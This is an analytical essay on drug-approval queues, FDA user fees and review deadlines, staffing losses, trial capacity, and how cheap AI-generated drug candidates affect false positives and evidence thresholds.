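The industry described the same period as a failure. In *Statement by David Gaugh, Senior Vice President, Sciences and Regulatory Affairs, GPhA*, Gaugh said on behalf of the generic manufacturers that the median time to approval had risen from 30 months to an estimated 48. Both accounts can be true, because the GAO grouped files by the year companies submitted them, while Gaugh's figures appear to group them by the year the FDA finished reviewing them. In early 2016, any file left over from before the fees began had been waiting at least 40 months,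 so every old file the agency approved pushed up the median. An office clearing a backlog will look slower on this measure until it has finished.

Gaugh's stronger point was that acting on an application is different from approving it. The FDA could count a letter listing faults as an action, but the company still had no approval. The Pew Charitable Trusts' *FDA approves more generic drugs but competition still lags* (2019) reports that the FDA approved 2,700 generics over the five years of the first fee program, 17% more than in the previous five, but that the median approval time did not fall significantly.

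The main reason was probably applications being sent back. Shanley (2019), in *Generics*, drew on another GAO report to explain why so few generics were approved the first time. Some companies followed a policy of "file first, figure it out later", and FDA reviewers gave inconsistent comments. Sometimes the original drug's label changed late in the review, so the generic's label had to change too. The fees solved the shortage of reviewers, but much of the trouble with poor applications and unclear standards remained.

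### China's backlog of 2015

In 2015 China had about 22,000 drug applications waiting, most of them for generics, and its review center had roughly 120 staff. Applying was cheap, and a few popular drugs had each drawn applications from more than 100 companies. The approval standard was also weak, because a new generic could copy an earlier generic without being compared directly to the original drug.

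Many of the files were unreliable. In July 2015 the Chinese regulator gave the companies behind 1,622 pending applications about a month to check their own clinical trial data. A company that found problems could withdraw its application without punishment, but if inspectors later discovered faked data, the regulator could refuse to accept its applications for years. Companies withdrew most of the applications, and the regulator rejected a smaller number. Together these made up about four-fifths of the applications that depended on trials.

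This does not mean that four-fifths of the trials were fraudulent. Some companies had probably kept poor records, and with penalties that severe, even an honest company might have preferred to start again. The order was effective because it shifted the first check to the people who already knew how good the data were, while inspectors would have needed years to examine every trial.

The 1,622 applications were only about 7% of the queue, so the withdrawals alone cannot have cleared it. China also raised its fees, required generics to match the original drug, and increased the review staff to about 600. By the end of 2017, about 4,000 applications were waiting. Too few reviewers, poor-quality applications and weak standards had all contributed to the backlog, and the government dealt with them all at once, so it is impossible to say how much each measure achieved.

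### The FDA's staff losses in 2025 and 2026

The most recent case began when the FDA's drug and biologics centers lost 18% of their staff during fiscal 2025 through layoffs, early retirements and resignations. The drug center shrank from 6,044 employees to 4,951, and the biologics center, which handles vaccines and gene therapies, shrank from 1,373 to 1,149, according to quarterly counts in the FDA's *Center for Drug Evaluation and Research & Center for Biologics Evaluation*. The consultant Steven Grossman calculated that the remaining staff would have to be 20% more productive to do the same work (Eglovitch, 2025, *FDA's drug and biologics centers report steep drop in headcount*).

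If the office in the earlier example lost 18% of its capacity, it could finish only 82 files a year while 90 arrived, so its queue would grow by 8 files a year. New applications to the FDA rose from 129 in fiscal 2024 to 157 in fiscal 2025 while its staff shrank, but that was a return to the usual number of applications after a quiet year.

Yet approvals in 2025 were close to normal. Of the 53 new drugs and biologics approved that year, only two took more than 12 months after the FDA accepted the application, according to an analysis summarized in the FDA Group's *FDA Drug Reviews Held Steady in 2025 Despite Historic Staffing Losses* (2026). Silverman's *Average Metrics In A Turbulent Year* (2026) also found that median review times matched the agency's goals.

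One explanation is that the cuts largely spared the people who review new drugs. The FDA Group reported that Makary, then commissioner, told senators the layoffs had included no scientific reviewers or inspectors. The FDA's accounts partly support this. Staff time on fee-funded drug work in the Office of New Drugs, which leads the reviews, fell by less than 2%, from the equivalent of 1,334 full-time employees to 1,313. But Makary's statement covered only layoffs, and reviewers could also retire or resign. Two-thirds of the drug center's net loss of staff came in the last three months of the fiscal year, so the accounts may not fully reflect it.

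Approval figures also give poor early warning of a slowdown, because they leave out drugs that are still waiting, which a slowdown would affect first. The investment bank RBC Capital Markets tracked deadlines instead and found that the FDA missed 11% of its goal dates in the third quarter of 2025, compared with an average of 4% before, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *FDA drug delays rise in Q3* (2025). BioSpace's *6 FDA Decisions To Watch in Q1 2026* (2026) cites RBC's estimate that the agency met only about 75% of its deadlines in the second half of the year, compared with a usual range of 85% to 90%.

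The FDA can also extend a deadline by three months if a company submits substantial new material during the review, which the agency may call a major amendment. The review still counts as on time if it meets the new date. Praxis, which makes an epilepsy drug, described its extra material as minor analyses and reformatting, but the FDA moved its decision from September 27 to December 27, 2026. Analysts at TD Cowen strongly believed that the staff cuts had contributed, according to Fierce Biotech's *Praxis faces FDA decision delay as analysts point finger at agency layoffs* (2026). The evidence is clearer for KalVista's 2025 delay, which the company said the FDA had blamed on "heavy workload and limited resources."

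Work without such firm deadlines was more exposed to staff losses. BioCentury's *Layoffs, lack of access to journals slow response to Vanda CRL appeal* (April 2025) predicted that the FDA would protect its fee-backed reviews and let its advice to companies suffer. By November, leaders of eight companies and institutions were saying in BioCentury's *FDA staffing exodus degrading oversight* (2025) that this had happened. The FDA's own figures do not show a decline in punctuality. It held or scheduled 83% of one common type of meeting on time in fiscal 2025, compared with 80% the year before, when the target was already 90%. These figures end in September 2025, though, and do not measure the quality of the advice. Bad advice could create more work later, because a company that misunderstands what the FDA wants may run the wrong trial or submit an application that the FDA sends back.

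Cuts to support staff can also reduce capacity. Janet Woodcock, a former head of the FDA's drug center, pointed out that the agency had kept its inspectors but dismissed the people who scheduled their visits. A reviewer waiting for a factory inspection cannot finish the file, even with time to spare. Woodcock predicted "mysterious slow-downs" whose cause would be hard to see from outside, in the Pink Sheet's *Trump's US FDA takeover similar to flat earth proponents running NASA*.

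The FDA's main remedy has been to hire again, with plans for more than 1,000 new staff (Fierce Biotech, *FDA says it's hiring more than 1,000 new staffers*). Hiring at the drug center picked up in early 2026, but more people left than joined (Pink Sheet, *US FDA's CDER, CBER Continue Hiring Staff, But More Continue To Leave*). In November the agency still had more than 1,000 open jobs, and a lawyer quoted in *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) did not expect the shortage to end soon. Leadership is also unsettled. Sara Brenner is acting commissioner for the second time, and some analysts expect the FDA to have no permanent head for the rest of President Trump's term (Gardner, 2026, *Sara Brenner again tapped to lead FDA as 'acting' commissioner*).

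Understaffing is the obvious explanation for the delays, since nothing suggests that applications suddenly got worse. The effect on new-drug reviews looks modest so far, with most decisions arriving on time and some arriving months late. The agency can now absorb a smaller increase in applications than it could in 2024.

### Trials as a second queue

Before a drug reaches the FDA's queue, it has to get through the queue for clinical trials. Trials need patients who have the right disease and agree to take part, and hospitals with the staff to treat and monitor them, and both are scarce. Each hospital must agree on a contract and a budget, obtain ethical approval, train its staff and receive the drug before it can enroll anyone. A company can add hospitals to reach more patients, but each new one has to go through the same steps.

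No one manages this queue as a whole. Suppose 500 people a year with a certain disease are eligible and willing to join a trial, and five companies each need 200 of them. If all five recruit at once and share the patients equally, each will take two years to fill its trial. If they recruit one after another, the first trial will be full in about five months and the last in two years, with an average wait of 1.2 years. Recruiting in turn would therefore let four companies finish sooner without delaying the fifth. But each company decides when to start, and none wants to go last, so they tend to compete for the same patients and slow one another down.

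Trials can also create rework. A trial that is too small or measures the wrong thing may end without a clear answer, and the company must then run another or abandon a drug that might have worked. Either way, the first trial has enrolled patients who could have joined other trials.

In 2026, the Department of Health and Human Services published Operation Trialblazer, the US government's current plan to speed up research, which involves the FDA, the National Institutes of Health and other agencies. According to *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays* (Bilodeau, 2026), it aims to update rules and procedures, help more patients take part in trials and make better use of data. The plan is partly a response to competition, because companies have been taking early trials to China and Australia. It includes the pilot for preparing IND applications with research institutions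 that Wu reported in September.

Faster review of investigational new drug applications can save a month at most, because review is already limited to 30 days. Companies could save more time by leaving out unnecessary manufacturing data, but the trials themselves would still take years.

Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of the AI trial company QuantHealth, called the plan a step in the right direction but told Bilodeau that regulatory speed does not guarantee scientific success. Beca thinks companies often design their trials badly, and starting a poorly designed trial sooner will not improve its answer. QuantHealth offers better trial design, so it has a commercial interest in this argument. The argument is still sound, and the failure rates in phase 2 and phase 3 give it some support.

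Faster trial starts could even lengthen the queue at phase 2. If Operation Trialblazer mainly speeds up the paperwork, more candidates will reach that phase at about the same time and compete for the same patients. Its efforts to bring more patients into trials could help more, because they would raise capacity at the stage where it is scarcest. Trial designers can also use adaptive and platform trials, which aim to get an answer from fewer patients.

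## False positives when candidates become cheap

A larger supply of candidates lengthens queues. It can also make a positive trial weaker evidence that a drug works, even if hospitals run the trial as well as before.

If 100 of 1,000 candidate drugs work, the base rate, meaning the share of candidates that work, is 10%. If each candidate gets a trial with 80% power and a type I error rate of 2.5%, 80 of the 100 effective drugs will pass, along with about 22 of the 900 ineffective ones, so about 78% of the drugs that pass will work. Adding 9,000 ineffective candidates lowers the base rate to 1%. The same 80 effective drugs pass, but so do about 248 ineffective ones, and the share of passing drugs that work drops to 24%.

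The general formula is:

share of passed candidates that work = (base rate × power) / (base rate × power + (1 − base rate) × type I error rate)

The number of candidates does not appear in it. If 900 of the 9,000 extra candidates had worked, the share would have stayed at 78%, and patients would have gained hundreds of effective drugs.

Requiring two independent trials would eliminate most of the false positives. At a base rate of 1%, 64 of the 100 effective drugs and about 6 of the 9,900 ineffective ones would pass both, so 91% of the passing drugs would work. However, this would require a second set of patients and miss 36 effective drugs instead of 20. The trials must also be truly independent, because if both rely on the same misleading measure, an ineffective drug that passes one will probably pass the other.

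### What today's trials can absorb

A base rate of 1% is far below the rate in today's pivotal trials, because phase 2 removes many weak candidates first. The first column below uses illustrative numbers chosen to roughly match the current pass rates of 28% in phase 2 and 55% in phase 3, on the assumption that phase 2 passes 80% of effective drugs and 12% of ineffective ones. In the second column, the share of effective drugs entering phase 2 is one-tenth of that in the first.

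| | Current mix | Weaker mix |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drugs among those entering phase 2 | 24% | 2.4% |
| Effective drugs among those entering phase 3 | 68% | 14% |
| Drugs that pass one pivotal trial | 55% | 13% |
| Effective drugs among those that pass one pivotal trial | 98.5% | 84% |
| Effective drugs among those that pass two | Over 99.9% | 99.4% |

The first sign of trouble would be many more failures in phase 3, where trials cost the most. The share of approvals that are false positives would also rise, from about 1 in 70 to 1 in 6 if the FDA relied on a single trial and nothing else.

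Prasad and Makary defend the FDA's one-trial default by arguing that companies are now less likely to test inert substances, which is a claim about the base rate. The arithmetic supports them for the current mix of candidates, since a second trial would remove only the last 1.5% of ineffective drugs. But they also wrote that the FDA expects the policy to cause a surge in drug development. If the surge consists of weaker candidates, it will undermine the reason for dropping the second trial.

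### Which way AI moves the base rate

A company that has to spend tens of millions of dollars on a trial wants to test its best candidate, so cheap design does not automatically put weak drugs into trials. AI lowers the base rate of effective drugs in trials when companies use a poor laboratory test to choose their best candidate, or when investors fund so many companies that the weaker ones can afford trials too. It raises the base rate when it helps companies find better targets, especially those supported by human genetic evidence.

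In an interview with Lubroth, *A Conversation with Jack Scannell*, the drug-productivity researcher Jack Scannell warned that if the laboratory models behind the data are poor, AI will only produce wrong answers faster. He was more hopeful about companies that start with realistic biology and then use AI to test more with it.

Pass rates alone can't show whether more of the drugs entering trials are effective because, as Scannell pointed out, they count both effective and ineffective drugs that pass. AI-discovered drugs have passed phase 2 about 40% of the time, in a very small sample. In the illustration above, a rise from 28% to 40% could mean that the share of effective drugs entering phase 2 had risen from 24% to 41%, or that the trials had become easier to pass, so that 27% of ineffective drugs passed instead of 12%. Phase 3 results would distinguish the two explanations, because about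 66% of the drugs would pass in the first case and 40% in the second.

### A better test or more candidates

Drug candidates have become much easier to produce before. During the 1980s and 1990s, new methods let each chemist make perhaps 800 times as many drug-like molecules a year, and DNA sequencing has become over a billion times faster since the 1970s. Yet the inflation-adjusted cost of research and development per new drug rose nearly 100-fold between 1950 and 2010 and, according to Scannell, has been roughly flat since.

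Scannell and Bosley (2016), in *When Quality Beats Quantity*, proposed that the tests companies used to choose candidates had become worse at predicting what would happen in patients. They defined a test's predictive validity as how closely its ranking of candidates matches the ranking that a more definitive, usually later, measurement would give. They expressed it as a correlation, ρ, where 0 means the test is useless and 1 means it ranks every candidate correctly.

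A simple case shows why ρ matters so much. A company scores N candidates with a laboratory test and takes the top scorer into trials. On average, the winner's true value is

ρ × (expected highest of N draws from a standard normal distribution)

measured in standard deviations above the average candidate. The top scorer is partly good and partly lucky, and only the fraction ρ of its lead carries over to patients.

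| Candidates tested | ρ = 0.3 | ρ = 0.4 | ρ = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.62 | 0.92 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 1,000 | 0.97 | 1.30 | 1.94 |
| 10,000 | 1.16 | 1.54 | 2.31 |

With the weakest test, screening 1,000 candidates instead of 10 roughly doubles the winner's expected value, from 0.46 to 0.97. Doubling ρ to 0.6 raises it nearly as much with only 10 candidates. A company using the weakest test would have to screen nearly 600 candidates to get the same result.

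Scannell and Bosley modeled a slightly different quantity, how many of the candidates a test selects turn out to be good. Across much of the range they examined, raising the correlation ρ by 0.1 helped more than testing ten times as many candidates, and in some cases it could offset a hundredfold difference in the number tested. They suspected that most people in drug discovery would dismiss a 0.1 change as noise. They also found that testing thousands more candidates achieves almost nothing when ρ is very low but is valuable when the test is good. This is the best argument for AI-generated candidates, provided that a good test is available first.

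Adding more mediocre tests is a poor substitute for one good test. In one of Scannell and Bosley's examples, where a tenth of candidates were good, a single test with a correlation of 0.9 needed 14 candidates for each good one it found. Two tests at 0.7 needed 33 and three at 0.6 needed 70, and the single test was still more reliable. A second test can even make the selection worse if it mostly repeats the first and predicts little about patients. Tests that fail for different reasons are more useful together. Scannell told Lubroth that he co-founded Etheros, a company working on neurodegeneration, because its compounds had done well in 12 blinded, placebo-controlled studies of very different injuries in macaques, rats, mice and pigs. He has a financial interest in that evidence, and the compounds still have to work in people.

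A better test also raises the share of candidates entering trials that work. If 1% of all candidates work and a company picks one at random for a trial, a drug that passes has a 24% chance of working. If the company instead picks the best of 1,000, the drug's chance of working before the trial is about 8% with ρ = 0.3 and 32% with ρ = 0.6. If it passes, those chances rise to about 73% and 94%.

These calculations assume that test scores and true values follow bell curves, that the candidates are independent draws from one population, and that the correlation holds even for extreme scores. Scannell and Bosley tried other distributions and often got similar results. The last assumption is the least likely to hold for AI-designed molecules. A system that designs molecules to score well may produce ones that do so only because of flaws in the test, and ρ would then be lower for its designs than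 for ordinary molecules. Scannell and Bosley warned that extra throughput is worthwhile only if it doesn't meaningfully reduce validity.

Companies haven't concentrated on better tests partly because nobody can measure ρ precisely without giving a large number of candidates to people. By the time a disease has enough approved drugs to check a test against, there is less reason to improve the test. Scannell and Bosley suspect that the average quality of the tests still in use has also fallen, because good tests lead to good treatments and researchers then move on to diseases without good treatments. Their hypothesis fits some of the history. In the early 1970s, James Black's team optimized stomach-acid drugs partly in live animals, measuring acid, drug levels and side effects together. Each round was slow and covered few compounds, but it was very informative.

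Incentives make the problem worse. Scannell said scientists rarely admit their disease models are poor because they fear managers will cancel their programs. Scannell and Bosley recommended assembling standard collections of drugs with known effects and running them through many tests so researchers could compare the tests.

### Where to set the threshold

However well companies choose candidates, the FDA still has to decide how strong the evidence must be. The usual 2.5% error rate is a convention, which *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?* (Montazerhodjat and Lo, 2015) traces to other industries, particularly manufacturing. Rejecting a good cancer drug can do more harm than rejecting a good manufactured part, because patients may die without the drug.

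Their working paper, which they later published with Leah Isakov, set the error rate by comparing those harms. The harm of approving an ineffective drug was its side effects, which they put at 0.07 per patient for every disease, on a scale from 0 (no loss of health) to 1 (death). They measured the harm of rejecting an effective drug by the severity of the disease, which they estimated from American figures for death and disability in 2010. They also counted harm during the trial, both to participants taking an ineffective drug and to everyone waiting for an effective one. A computer can then find the trial size and error rate that minimize the total expected harm.

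| Disease | Severity | Best type I error rate | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 0.71 | 27.9% | 1,027 |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 0.49 | 16.6% | 1,300 |
| Lung cancer | 0.45 | 14.6% | 1,373 |
| Alzheimer's disease | 0.18 | 5.1% | 1,845 |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 1.3% | 2,387 |
| Prostate cancer | 0.05 | 1.2% | 2,414 |

The published version of "Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?" (Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat, 2019) puts the optimal false-positive threshold at 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer, compared with the conventional 2.5%. By this reasoning, the FDA is too strict about the deadliest diseases and slightly too lenient about milder ones.

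The best error rate depends heavily on the share of candidates that work, which the working paper set at 50%. If 60% of pancreatic cancer candidates worked, the best error rate would be 51.2%, so a drug could pass after doing slightly worse than the placebo. The same equations give 3.9% if 10% of candidates work and 1.4% if 1% do. A large supply of weak candidates would therefore justify a stricter threshold than today's, even for pancreatic cancer. If the FDA adopted the 27.9% error rate and the share of candidates that work then fell to 1%, only about 3% of the drugs that passed would work.

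Half is a reasonable guess for phase 3 today, but a regulator using this method would have to keep checking it. Montazerhodjat and Lo note that the FDA sees confidential results from across the industry, so it can estimate base rates for particular targets better than anyone else. The agency is already moving towards using prior evidence formally. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on basing a trial's main conclusions on Bayesian methods, which combine earlier evidence with the trial's own data.

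### What the calculation leaves out

Montazerhodjat and Lo counted harm to health but not financial costs. An insurer that pays for a useless drug has less to spend on useful ones. They also used one side-effect figure for every disease, which is crude because some cancer drugs are far more toxic than a typical pill. They averaged severity over each disease, which hides the difference between a slow-growing prostate tumor and a lethal one.

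A more serious omission is the scarcity of trial patients. The pancreatic cancer trial in the table would need 2,054 people, about one in eleven of the 22,670 Americans who had the disease by the paper's count. The calculation includes the delay that one trial causes but not the loss of other trials that could have enrolled those patients. That loss would grow if looser standards attracted more candidates.

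Trust is harder to measure. If half of candidates are effective, about 22% of the pancreatic cancer drugs that passed at an error rate of 27.9% would not work, compared with about 1% of diabetes drugs. Patients and doctors would need to know that "FDA-approved" meant something different for each disease. Some dying patients would accept those odds. Montazerhodjat and Lo suggested that an advisory board of patients, doctors, companies and others help set the weights, while FDA officials kept the final decisions. An open procedure like this would probably help. But former FDA officials objected even to the one-trial default, and varying the error rate by disease would be a bigger change.

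### The incentive to gamble

When candidates are cheap, the most important objection is that companies respond to the threshold. *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (Bates, Jordan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that knows its drug does nothing. A trial costs $10 million and passes a useless drug 5% of the time. If approval is worth $100 million, the company would lose $5 million on average by running the trial, so it doesn't run it. If approval is worth $1 billion, the company gains $40 million on average. If companies then tested 20 useless drugs for every good one, 56% of approved drugs would be useless.

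Testing a useless drug is profitable on average whenever the type I error rate multiplied by the profit from approval exceeds the cost of testing. Bates and colleagues put that cost at $50 million for phase 3. At that cost, a useless drug would have to be worth more than $80 billion to justify two trials at the usual threshold. With a single trial at 2.5%, the figure is $2 billion. At the 27.9% proposed for pancreatic cancer, it is about $180 million, which many cancer drugs would exceed. Bates and colleagues make this criticism of Isakov and colleagues, whose analysis takes the mix of candidates as given.

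Lo had argued the opposite in Outsourcing-Pharma's *Clinical trial study design* (2017), saying that permitting higher error rates for dire diseases would lead to more approvals and so encourage companies to develop innovative drugs. Both effects are real, but they differ greatly in size. In the pancreatic cancer trial above, raising the error rate from 2.5% to 27.9% increases an effective drug's chance of passing from 81% to 99%, but makes a useless drug about eleven times as likely to pass.

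Bates and colleagues concede that in practice few companies know their drug is useless. Insurers may refuse to pay much for a drug with marginal evidence, and a company that sells useless drugs risks lawsuits and its reputation. Whether a trial is worth the gamble also depends heavily on its cost. An earlier analysis by the economist Aleksey Tetenov found that an error rate of up to 15% would still deter gambling on an average drug. But a company can gamble without being certain that its drug is useless. Bates and colleagues point to a "seemingly infinite supply of abandoned drug candidates" that looser standards could bring back, and AI adds to that supply.

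Bates and colleagues propose tying the reward to the evidence. A company would pay for its trial and receive a license to earn profits up to a cap, and stronger results would raise the cap. The regulator would set the caps so that a useless drug could never earn more, on average, than its trial had cost. Bates and colleagues proved that when useless candidates vastly outnumber good ones, only rules with this property are sure to avoid doing more harm than good. The FDA has no power to cap profits, so it could not adopt the scheme as it stands. Later work stays within the regulator's existing powers. In *Strategic Hypothesis Testing* (2025), for example, the regulator chooses an ordinary significance threshold knowing that it will affect which companies apply.

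The incentive rule can still set a ceiling on the error rate. If a trial costs $50 million and approval is worth $1 billion, the error rate should be no higher than 5%, however deadly the disease. For pancreatic cancer, that ceiling would rule out most of the leniency Isakov and colleagues recommend but still allow twice the usual 2.5%. The ceiling also falls as testing gets cheaper. If a better trial design halved the cost to $25 million, the highest safe error rate would halve to 2.5%.

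## User fees, review deadlines and AI-assisted review

The FDA needs staff to apply whatever standard of evidence it sets. In 1992, when taxpayers still paid for all of these staff, the average review of a new drug took more than 29 months, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Comments on FDA's PDUFA VIII Reauthorization Process* (2026). That year, Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), which introduced user fees from companies in exchange for review deadlines.

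### Who pays, and what the FDA promises

In fiscal 2027, a company owes the FDA $4,600,753 when it files a drug application that needs clinical data, or half that if the application needs none. Once the drug is approved, the company also owes $416,857 a year for each product, up to five products per application. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* lists these rates and the exceptions. Drugs for rare diseases are exempt from the application fee, and a small company can ask the FDA to waive it for its first application. According to a Federal Register notice, the agency sets the rates so that 20% of the revenue comes from application fees and 80% from the annual fees on approved drugs.

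User fees must add to the FDA's public funding and can't replace it. Congress enforces this by letting the FDA collect and spend fees only while its ordinary funding stays above a level fixed in law.

In return, the FDA accepts deadlines, called goal dates. For a drug with a new active ingredient, staff have 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. They then aim to act within 10 months, or within 6 if the drug has priority because it could be a significant improvement for a serious condition. The agency can meet the deadline without approving the drug, because a complete response letter also counts as acting. It aims to meet the goal date for 90% of applications. If a company resubmits, the agency gets a new deadline of two months for minor corrections or six for larger ones.

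No law requires the FDA to meet these dates, but it is under pressure to do so because the program expires every five years. To renew it, the agency has to negotiate a new agreement with industry, and Congress has to pass it. The FDA has mostly met the dates so far. It acted on time on 65 of the 69 fiscal 2024 applications for new active ingredients and biologics that had come due, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*.

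The median approval times of 8 and 12 months equal the goals of 6 and 10 months plus the 60-day filing period, so reviewers evidently use nearly all the time they have. The median for standard drugs rose to 15 months in fiscal 2023, partly because many of the applications had received three-month extensions.

### What happens to the money when applications rise

The FDA sets its application fee by dividing the application-fee share of the revenue it needs by the number of applications it expects. Base revenue for fiscal 2027 is about $1.52 billion, according to RAPS's *FDA unveils FY 2027 user fee rates*. Application fees supply a fifth of that, about $300 million, or roughly 66 full fees. If the agency expected twice as many paying applications, each fee would be about half as much and the total would stay the same. The law allows an adjustment for growing workload, but without it a surge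 in applications lowers the fee and leaves the FDA with less money for each review.

AI-designed candidates first reach the agency in investigational new drug applications, which carry no fee. Reviewing these applications takes staff time, but a start-up with no drugs on the market may pay nothing until it applies for approval years later.

The application fee does little to screen out weak candidates. A company that applies for approval has usually spent tens of millions of dollars on a pivotal trial, so another $4.6 million will seldom deter it. If the FDA turns the drug down, the company can resubmit without paying again. Charging for resubmissions would give companies a stronger reason to get the first application right, although they would object, sometimes fairly, that the FDA had not told them clearly what it wanted.

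### The proposed agreement for 2028 to 2032

The current user-fee program expires on September 30, 2027. The FDA published a draft of the next agreement in August 2026 and must send Congress the final text by January 15, 2027 (Akin Gump, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026). *PDUFA VIII* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that the review goals would not change. Most of the new measures are meant to get more drugs approved in the first round of review. For applications filed in fiscal 2024, the first-round approval rate so far is 76% for priority drugs and 68% for the rest.

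The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls manufacturing problems a leading cause of complete response letters, even for drugs with strong clinical data. Under the draft, a company could meet the FDA three to six months before applying to discuss its factories, and again if an inspection found faults. The agency could then extend the goal date once, by three months, to give the company time to fix them, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter* (2026). For the company, a three-month extension is usually better than a rejection and a new round of review. But if the FDA counts these extensions as it counts existing ones, it will still report a decision made three months after the original goal date as on time.

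The FDA would also give priority to companies' questions about the design of pivotal trials. This could save more time than anything else in the draft, because a design fault takes weeks to correct if reviewers find it before the trial starts, but can take years if they find it later.

The staffing provisions are less reassuring. Brossi, Werner and Klock (2026) note in *FDA Releases Draft GDUFA, PDUFA Commitment Letters* that the draft cites "high attrition" among FDA staff. The agency would reserve enough fee money to restore staffing to the fiscal 2025 level and could spend it only on hiring and keeping reviewers. Yet base revenue would fall by $48.3 million, about 3% of this year's total, because negotiators expect $56 million in administrative savings and are adding less than $8 million for new positions. Akin Gump also reports that the draft ends a separate adjustment for hiring and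 retention and limits the one that raises revenue when workload grows.

These terms suit a steady number of applications. If AI increases that number before 2032, the FDA will be less able to raise money than it is now. The draft itself may attract more applications, because it halves the fee for companies that run a phase 1 trial in the United States. At a public meeting on the draft, participants asked the FDA about this possibility and whether it could hire and keep enough people.

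### What faster review was worth

Average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The drug lag also reversed. According to the Chamber's figures, 70% of new medicines were first approved outside the United States in 1992, and today about 70% are first approved inside it.

Approval times might have fallen somewhat without the fees. In *Industry funding of the FDA*, Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues (2005) compared approval times with those they would have expected had Congress not acted, and concluded that the program had shortened them substantially. They found no statistically significant change in the share of drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons. But only a few percent of drugs are ever withdrawn for safety reasons, so they could have missed a sizable increase.

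In *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (2005), the same economists, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, estimated that faster access had been worth 180,000 to 310,000 years of life. They also estimated an "extreme upper bound" of about 56,000 life-years lost to drugs that companies submitted under the program and later withdrew. It is an upper bound because the FDA would probably have approved many of those drugs anyway, only later.

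By these figures, the program did far more good than harm, but the benefit and the harm were measured differently. Philipson and colleagues estimated an economic gain of $18 billion to $31 billion and converted it into life-years, at what works out to $100,000 each, rather than counting patients whose lives faster approval had extended. Most of the lower figure is company profit. The gain to consumers alone was $5 billion to $19 billion, or 50,000 to 190,000 life-years at the same rate. The low end of that range is slightly below the upper bound on the harm, which excludes harm from drugs that stayed on sale with new warnings. Faster review probably still helped patients on balance, since it would have done net harm only if both the lowest benefit and the highest harm were right, but the margin is smaller than the headline numbers suggest.

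### Drugs approved just before the deadline

An average can hide safety problems with particular drugs. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared new drugs the FDA approved in the two months before a goal date with those it approved at other times. It reported three odds ratios, which compare the odds of an event in the two groups.

| Later event | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
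|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Maker discontinued at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, the drugs approved close to a deadline included the painkiller Vioxx, which left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug center at the time, replied that the agency does not approve drugs before it is ready and can always refuse one.

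The FDA also said it could not reproduce the numbers. According to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*, its officials argued that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline. In July 2008 Carpenter admitted missing four or five black-box warnings, but said the FDA's records were missing others. After the corrections, 15% of 88 drugs approved near a deadline between 1993 and 2005 later had a severe safety problem, compared with 5% of 226 others, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines, Safety*. The original figures were 14% and 3%.

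The correction weakens the finding but does not eliminate it. The percentages imply an odds ratio of about 3.4, down from 5.3, with a confidence interval of very roughly 1.5 to 8. That estimate depends on about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other, so reclassifying a few of them would change it noticeably. The two sides also seem to have counted deadlines differently, because 88 of 314 drugs is 28%, far from a vast majority.

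Even with perfect data, the deadline might not be the cause. Reviewers finish easy files early and need all the available time for hard ones, and a worrying side effect makes a drug's file harder to review. But if that were the whole explanation, drugs approved after the deadline should do at least as badly as those approved just before it. The comparison group included these later approvals as well.

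Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, returned to the question with more years of data and more kinds of safety problem. They again found that decisions piled up just before deadlines and that drugs approved then had more safety problems afterwards. They argue that this happens because a missed deadline is visible at once, whereas a poor decision may take years to come to light. They compare the deadline to a dean's limit of 30 minutes for each term paper a professor grades. The limit doesn't affect a professor who used to spend 15 minutes, but one who used to spend an hour has to leave something out. They suggest that under deadline pressure the FDA leaves out the last stage of its work, such as settling the label and planning how to manage the drug's risks. The proposed agreement might help because the FDA would commit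 to sending comments on the label one to two months before the goal date.

The economists Schick, Lanthier and Clark Nardinelli, the last of whom worked at the FDA, disputed this study as well. In *Time Enough for Safety*, they argued that the data contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious alternative explanations. The bunching of decisions before deadlines is well established, and the FDA's latest medians still show it, but whether this bunching makes drugs less safe remains uncertain. Carpenter and colleagues accept that deadlines could be worth having even if it does, provided patients gain enough from earlier decisions.

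### Whether the payers control the regulator

Critics of the program say that an agency whose salaries depend on drug companies will come to treat them as customers. That dependence has grown since 2008, when fees covered about $340 million of the $680 million the FDA expected to spend on reviewing new drugs. Today's base fee revenue is more than four times that $340 million, before adjusting for inflation.

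The usual reply to the concern that user fees encourage approval is that a company pays the same application fee whether or not the FDA approves its drug. The way the FDA sets its rates strengthens this reply. An approved drug brings in annual fees, but the agency fixes the total to be collected first, so another approval mainly divides that total among more products.

Generic drugs also count against the simplest version of the charge, that fees make the FDA more lenient. Their manufacturers began paying fees in 2012, and the FDA continued to send most of their applications back at the first attempt. Drugs for rare diseases don't fit the charge well either. They are exempt from the application fee, yet the FDA has often been more flexible about the evidence for them than for ordinary drugs. Pressure from patients and Congress explains this flexibility better than fees do.

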